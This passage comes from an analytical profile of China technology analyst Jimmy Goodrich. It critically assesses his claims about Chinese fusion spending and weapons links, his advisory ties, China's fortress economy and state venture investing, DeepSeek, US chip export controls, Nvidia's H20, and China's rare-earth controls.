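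A month later, in February 2026, Goodrich and David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, used the figure differently in *China May Grab a Lead in the Race for Military Fusion*, an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that nuclear weapons laboratories in western China have received "close to $10 billion" for inertial fusion alone. The two versions can't both be right unless nearly all of the money goes to weapons laboratories, and the brief describes large spending on tokamaks, which civilian institutes run. Goodrich and Feith may have had new information, or someone may have shortened the claim too far. Without an explanation, the brief's version is safer to use.

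*Fusion and the Future of American Power*, a paper from the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for American producers, repeats the stronger version in almost the same words. The paper also says that China has committed more than $10 billion to a single laser facility, a claim that neither the brief nor the newspaper's figure supports.

JP Allain, who heads the US Energy Department's fusion office, gave a competing estimate of Chinese spending: about $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the US government's fusion budget, according to Law in Action's *The Race for Fusion*. At that rate, $10 billion would be almost seven years of spending. That is plausible for a national total that includes several large construction projects, but much less plausible for the weapons laboratories alone, although Allain's estimate may leave out secret military money.

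### The link to nuclear weapons

Goodrich mainly argues in the brief that this research will help China build better nuclear weapons, whether or not it ever produces electricity. Part of the argument is well supported. CAEP designs China's nuclear weapons and leads the fusion work. A Z-pinch or a large laser can briefly create conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion, and the United States uses its own machines this way to maintain its warheads without underground tests. Goodrich also quoted CAEP researchers who wrote that work in this field would be "focused on serving strategic defense applications" in the near and medium term, alongside civilian fusion.

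He went further, writing that the new machines could help China develop lighter warheads with higher yields, or protect them against American missile defences. He also mentioned space lasers powered by nuclear explosions. For these claims he relied mostly on general Western sources, including a 2013 BBC article on outlandish ideas for missile defence. The sources describe what such research might make possible, but they don't show that China is working on it. Goodrich mostly used the word "could", presenting these uses as possibilities.

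The newspaper article brought fusion into the debate about nuclear testing. Feith and Goodrich began with an American official's statement that China had carried out a secret underground test in June 2020, and with President Trump's promise to resume American tests. They called that "important work" and presented fusion as another area where China was setting a threatening pace. The emphasis had changed since the brief, in which Goodrich proposed that the government share the cost of private fusion machines and adapt them for national security research, but did not ask for a return to testing. It is not clear whether Feith or Goodrich wanted to connect the subjects.

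Goodrich does not appear to have published any further research papers or testified to Congress between that article and December 2026.

### What open Chinese sources can establish

Five-year plans, procurement notices and job advertisements are good evidence that officials approved a project and that an institution is spending money on it, but they don't reliably show when the project will work. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that China's Shenguang laser project aimed to achieve ignition by 2020, a target it missed. Peng and other scientists wrote in 2018 that they wanted a Z-pinch machine of at least 50 million amperes by 2025. The roadmap in Goodrich's brief now gives 2028 for Julong-2.

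Satellite images can correct official documents, but only to a limited extent. Images from late 2025 show a very large building under construction on CAEP's campus, which analysts think is a laser facility at least 50 per cent larger than the American one. Goodrich inferred from such images that the laser would also deliver more energy. That is reasonable, but a building's size is weak evidence of how well the equipment inside will perform. He was more careful about Julong-2, writing only that construction in the area was "potentially" for a large pulsed power device.

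Secrecy limits this method most on military subjects. The Federation of American Scientists also reported that three of China's 16 national "megaprojects" were classified, and that two specialists considered laser fusion a likely candidate for one of them. If they were right, any total from open sources could miss part of the budget. Goodrich also had to guess who is in charge. He thought a new Communist Party commission on science was "likely" to be coordinating fusion research and "almost undoubtedly" gave priority to the oceans, but he cited no document for either claim.

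Public statements by Chinese scientists also call for some caution, since researchers everywhere have reason to tell their government that their field is vital to national security. Peng is the main advocate of the hybrid reactor, and his two companies' prospects depend on it, so his claim that it is the cheapest route to fusion power is partly promotional. The government's decision to put Julong-2 in its five-year plan is much stronger evidence that the state takes the idea seriously.

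## Interviews, press comment and advisory work

Goodrich publishes research a few times a year. In interviews and comments to reporters, he also discusses subjects his papers don't cover, such as whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China.

### Advisory work and memberships

Goodrich advises Western technology firms, start-ups, venture capital firms and other investors on China, according to his IGCC biography. He also speaks and runs training at universities, think tanks and corporate events. The biography doesn't name his clients or say that they pay him, but companies normally pay for this kind of advice.

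This matters because many of the decisions he discusses involve a lot of money. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China helps some companies and hurts others, and the national fusion strategy he has proposed would probably benefit fusion start-ups and their investors. There is no sign that clients influence what he says, and the work probably teaches him things an academic would not hear. But without a list of clients, a reader can't check whether any of them has a stake in a particular question. This was easier to judge when he spoke for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), because everyone knew whom he represented.

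He also sits on the Strategic Council of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank whose chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, firmly supports export controls. In April 2026 Alperovitch told a House committee that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Goodrich's own statements on export controls have been more qualified. He is also a member of the Global Taiwan Institute's 2026–2027 task force on relations between the United States and Taiwan.

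### Is China preparing for war?

In August 2024 Lindsay Shingler interviewed Goodrich for IGCC's podcast about his paper *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*. He had read roughly a decade of Xi Jinping's speeches and party documents to see whether China was preparing for war. In the interview, *Gray Rhinos and Black Swans* (Goodrich, 2024), he said he had found no explicit statement that it was. But he said Xi had repeatedly told officials to get ready for "extreme situations", and that some party journals and state media had written that this meant war.

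Goodrich used the term "fortress economy" for one that could keep running through such a crisis. China would hold larger reserves of food and energy and have a domestic source for every important industrial input, even if the domestic version was worse than the import. He thought the plans were defensive, although a country that intended to attack would take many of the same steps.

Goodrich had some evidence that China was acting on these plans. The government had announced more than $100 billion in long-term bonds, many of them for fortress economy projects, and China had become the world's largest importer of chipmaking machines. It was also raising its stocks of some basic goods from about 15 days' supply to 30, a figure he remembered from The Economist. He conceded that the larger stocks might only be meant to steady prices. The machine imports are ambiguous too, because Chinese chipmakers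 had good reason to buy before Washington banned more sales, even if no one expected a war.

Shingler asked whether Xi might be exaggerating the danger to strengthen his own power. Goodrich thought the warnings had helped Xi, but said Xi's language became most extreme only in 2020, when he "had already secured his third term". The date is wrong, since Xi's third term as party leader began in October 2022. Xi was already very strong in 2020, because China had abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, but he still had a political reason to talk about danger. Goodrich also said Xi had repeated the warning so often that he probably believed it, which may be true but is a guess.

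### The state as a venture capital investor

In his December 2024 interview with Elizabeth Economy of the Hoover Institution, Goodrich explained how he thinks Chinese industrial policy works. He said Beijing sets a distant target, such as a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and leaves provinces, state-owned companies and entrepreneurs to work out how to reach it. It may fund two or three companies to make the same thing and then back the best one. Goodrich compared this to venture capital, where an investor can lose money on most start-ups as long as a few do very well. He said others had coined the term "venture capital state".

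Goodrich thought that China's political system tolerated failed investments better than the American one, where a single large bankruptcy could turn politicians against industrial policy. This difference helps to explain why so much waste hasn't ended the programme. Economy replied that American venture capitalists tolerate failure very well. Goodrich agreed, since his point was about governments.

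But the comparison fails because venture capitalists make money by selling their shares, and Goodrich himself said that China "doesn't know how to exit their investments". He preferred the way Taiwan had handled TSMC, now the main manufacturer of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan's government began with 48.5 per cent of the company, protected it from the market for about two decades and gave 20 years of tax credits for factory equipment. It reduced its stake once TSMC was successful. South Korea did much the same with Samsung and LG.

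In both places, private managers ran the companies, whereas most of the Chinese government's money has gone to state-owned firms. Goodrich saw Huawei as a partial exception because it works with the state-owned chipmaker SMIC and state research institutes but has private management. He thought it might be a one-off.

China was also becoming less like a venture capitalist. After the pandemic and the government's crackdown on internet companies, private investors had less money and confidence, so the state became the main backer of many Chinese venture funds. Goodrich said officials tend to care more about whether a fund will bring a factory to their district than whether a product will sell in five or ten years. They may also fund difficult technology that private investors find too slow. The comparison therefore fits Beijing's way of spreading its investments better than its reasons for making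 them.

He also drew lessons for the United States, arguing that Washington should stand by Intel, which was then struggling, and avoid taking control of companies or making them dependent on public money. He expected the CHIPS and Science Act's tax credit to be worth about twice the act's $39 billion in factory subsidies. He thought this would suit Republicans, who generally prefer tax cuts to grants.

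Near the end of their conversation, Goodrich told Economy that young analysts all wanted to study chips and AI, and that he could count the people working on Chinese basic science on one or two hands. A senior figure in Chinese science had told him that China did not expect to catch up soon in today's applied technologies, but was much more confident about the next ones, such as quantum technology. This helps explain why he later wrote about fusion and the oceans.

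### Inventing AI and spreading it

Economy also asked Goodrich about *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would eventually win in AI, largely because it had so much data. Goodrich thought Lee was right that the United States would lead in hardware but wrong about data. American companies can draw on data from most of the world, while Chinese companies mostly have what people produce on the Chinese internet.

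Lee also expected China to be better at putting AI to use. Goodrich agreed that this mattered, and thought a country needed both to invent a technology and to spread it through its economy. The US Energy Department paid for much of the early research on today's batteries and solar cells, but China learned to make them cheaply in huge numbers and now dominates both industries. Chinese start-ups similarly took the lead in facial recognition because the government bought so many surveillance cameras.

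In March 2025, the online magazine US-China Today interviewed Goodrich about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had caused a sharp fall in share prices that January. He said that neither the American nor the Chinese market is large enough on its own to make a company a world leader, so the two countries were in "a battle of ecosystems". They would compete for talent and foreign customers, and in energy and chips as well as AI models.

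Goodrich said that DeepSeek had used just under 2,000 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI and other leading companies had used tens of thousands. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because DeepSeek's figure excludes experiments before the final training run. His stronger evidence was that most of DeepSeek's staff had trained at Chinese universities. He concluded that the United States had little advantage left in software and that its lead was in hardware and infrastructure. If he was right, chip controls affect the part of AI where the United States is clearly ahead.

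### Whether export controls work

In the Hoover Institution interview, Goodrich would not say whether the controls had worked. The main rules were only two years old, and a new chip takes two or three years to design. China had also got around them by stockpiling, smuggling and, for a time, getting access to TSMC. "Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce," he said. When Economy asked what the Biden administration should have done differently on China, he again chose enforcement.

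Economy suggested that the controls had made China move faster towards self-sufficiency. Goodrich only partly agreed. He said China had already been investing in every technology the United States later restricted and had since invested more, but he wasn't sure whether the controls or the general collapse in relations had caused the increase.

By March 2025 he was more definite, and told US-China Today that the controls were "both a constraint and a catalyst". They kept China from buying Nvidia's newest chips and the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which manufacturers need to make the most advanced chips. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and machines. He thought the controls could only delay China, and that the United States should use the time to strengthen its own research. He pointed out that China was increasing its science spending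 by more than 10 per cent while US federal spending was flat or falling.

On IGCC's podcast in 2024, Goodrich still held a view he had expressed for SIA, that acting without allies often fails and hurts American companies. His complaint about enforcement is newer. A chip industry representative had little reason to make it, since stricter enforcement would have cost some SIA members sales. He may have changed his mind after leaving SIA, or he may have thought so earlier but not been in a position to say it.

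### Nvidia's H20 chip

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the limits the US government set in 2023. The government banned sales of the chip to China in April 2025. In August it allowed them in return for a 15 per cent fee, according to *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025).

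Goodrich discussed the decision that month on TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN Digest's *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025) summarizes his argument. The summary appears to be machine-generated, so it is a reasonable guide to his main points but not to his wording. It includes no explicit call for a ban, though the argument clearly supports one.

Goodrich thought the H20 was the cheapest chip in the world for inference, which means running a trained AI model. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) called the same chip "heavily downgraded". Both descriptions can be right, because the H20 does far fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's best chips but moves data in and out of memory quickly, and inference depends heavily on that. Nvidia could also supply millions of H20s, and no Chinese manufacturer could match that volume in the near term.

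Goodrich was more worried about security than about commercial competition. He argued that with enough H20s, China could run AI agents that search for weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. It could also use networks of drones to collect battlefield communications, transcribe them and send the analysis to commanders immediately. Both uses are possible, but the Chinese military would probably get priority for the country's chips even without the H20. His argument is therefore more convincing for large cyber operations, which might need dozens of data centres, than for smaller military systems.

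Nvidia argues that staying out of China is itself a security risk, because its absence helps Chinese chipmakers catch up. It also has a lot of money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025 and at hundreds of billions by the end of the decade, Axios reported.

Many Chinese developers have used CUDA, the software for running AI on Nvidia's chips, since university. In Goodrich's view, this made the H20 more dangerous because they could use the chip immediately. But it also supports Nvidia's case, since developers who keep using CUDA have less reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

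Much depends on how Beijing would respond if Nvidia returned to China. According to TBPN Digest, Goodrich said that Chinese AI companies wanted the best chips from anywhere, while Xi had set a target of self-sufficiency and the government steered state contracts to domestic suppliers. If Beijing will support Huawei regardless, Nvidia's sales would slow Huawei only a little and give China computing power it lacks, so Goodrich has the better argument. But if Beijing also discourages Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, there would be few sales and little risk.

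President Trump approved the export of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China in December 2025, with the US government taking 25 per cent of sales. Goodrich made his comments four months earlier, so they don't show what he thought of that decision, although his reasoning would seem to apply even more strongly to the H200.

He also complained that plans for new American controls leaked months in advance, which gave China time to stockpile. This is close to what he had told Economy about enforcement, which makes the summary somewhat easier to trust.

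### Rare earths and other press comments

Press quotations are much shorter than these interviews, and reporters choose them, often from a long conversation. They show that Goodrich held a view but usually not how he reached it.

On 9 October 2025, China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export certain goods made outside China if the goods contained traces of some Chinese rare earths, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Bradsher and Tobin (2025) reported in the New York Times article *China Clamps Down Even Harder on Rare Earths* that the threshold was 0.1 percent of a product's value.

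Goodrich said that China was "playing hardball" and that the move could give it "complete control" of the world's supply chain for AI and modern electronics. He also said it was "impossible to know" whether a product contained 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths.

The last remark is the most useful. A company that can't tell whether it needs a licence can't reliably obey the rule, so Beijing could choose whom to punish. "Complete control" goes too far, even with the word "could". China has a very strong position in some materials, and a single refinery near Shanghai makes all of the ultrapure dysprosium used in certain parts for chips. But chipmakers hold stocks, and companies in the United States and Europe were already building magnet factories. Over time the Chinese controls should also push firms to find other suppliers, as Goodrich had expected the American controls to do, though the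 quotations don't include this point.

His prediction went untested at first, because China suspended the controls for a year in November 2025 after a trade agreement with the United States, as Huld (2025) explained in *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*

Goodrich told Economy in 2024 that the ability to attract foreign scientists was perhaps the United States' greatest strength, and that the country should keep working with Chinese researchers except where the work had a clear military use. He cited joint work on supercomputers that had ended up being used to simulate nuclear weapons as an example of what to avoid.

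About a year later, The Wire China reported that the US Energy Department had discouraged American scientists from attending an international fusion conference in Chengdu. The article quoted Goodrich on the Trump administration's research freezes and layoffs, but not on the conference itself. He thought the freezes and layoffs were bad for American technology in the long term, and said the United States was "not necessarily making the best case" to foreign scientists deciding where to work.
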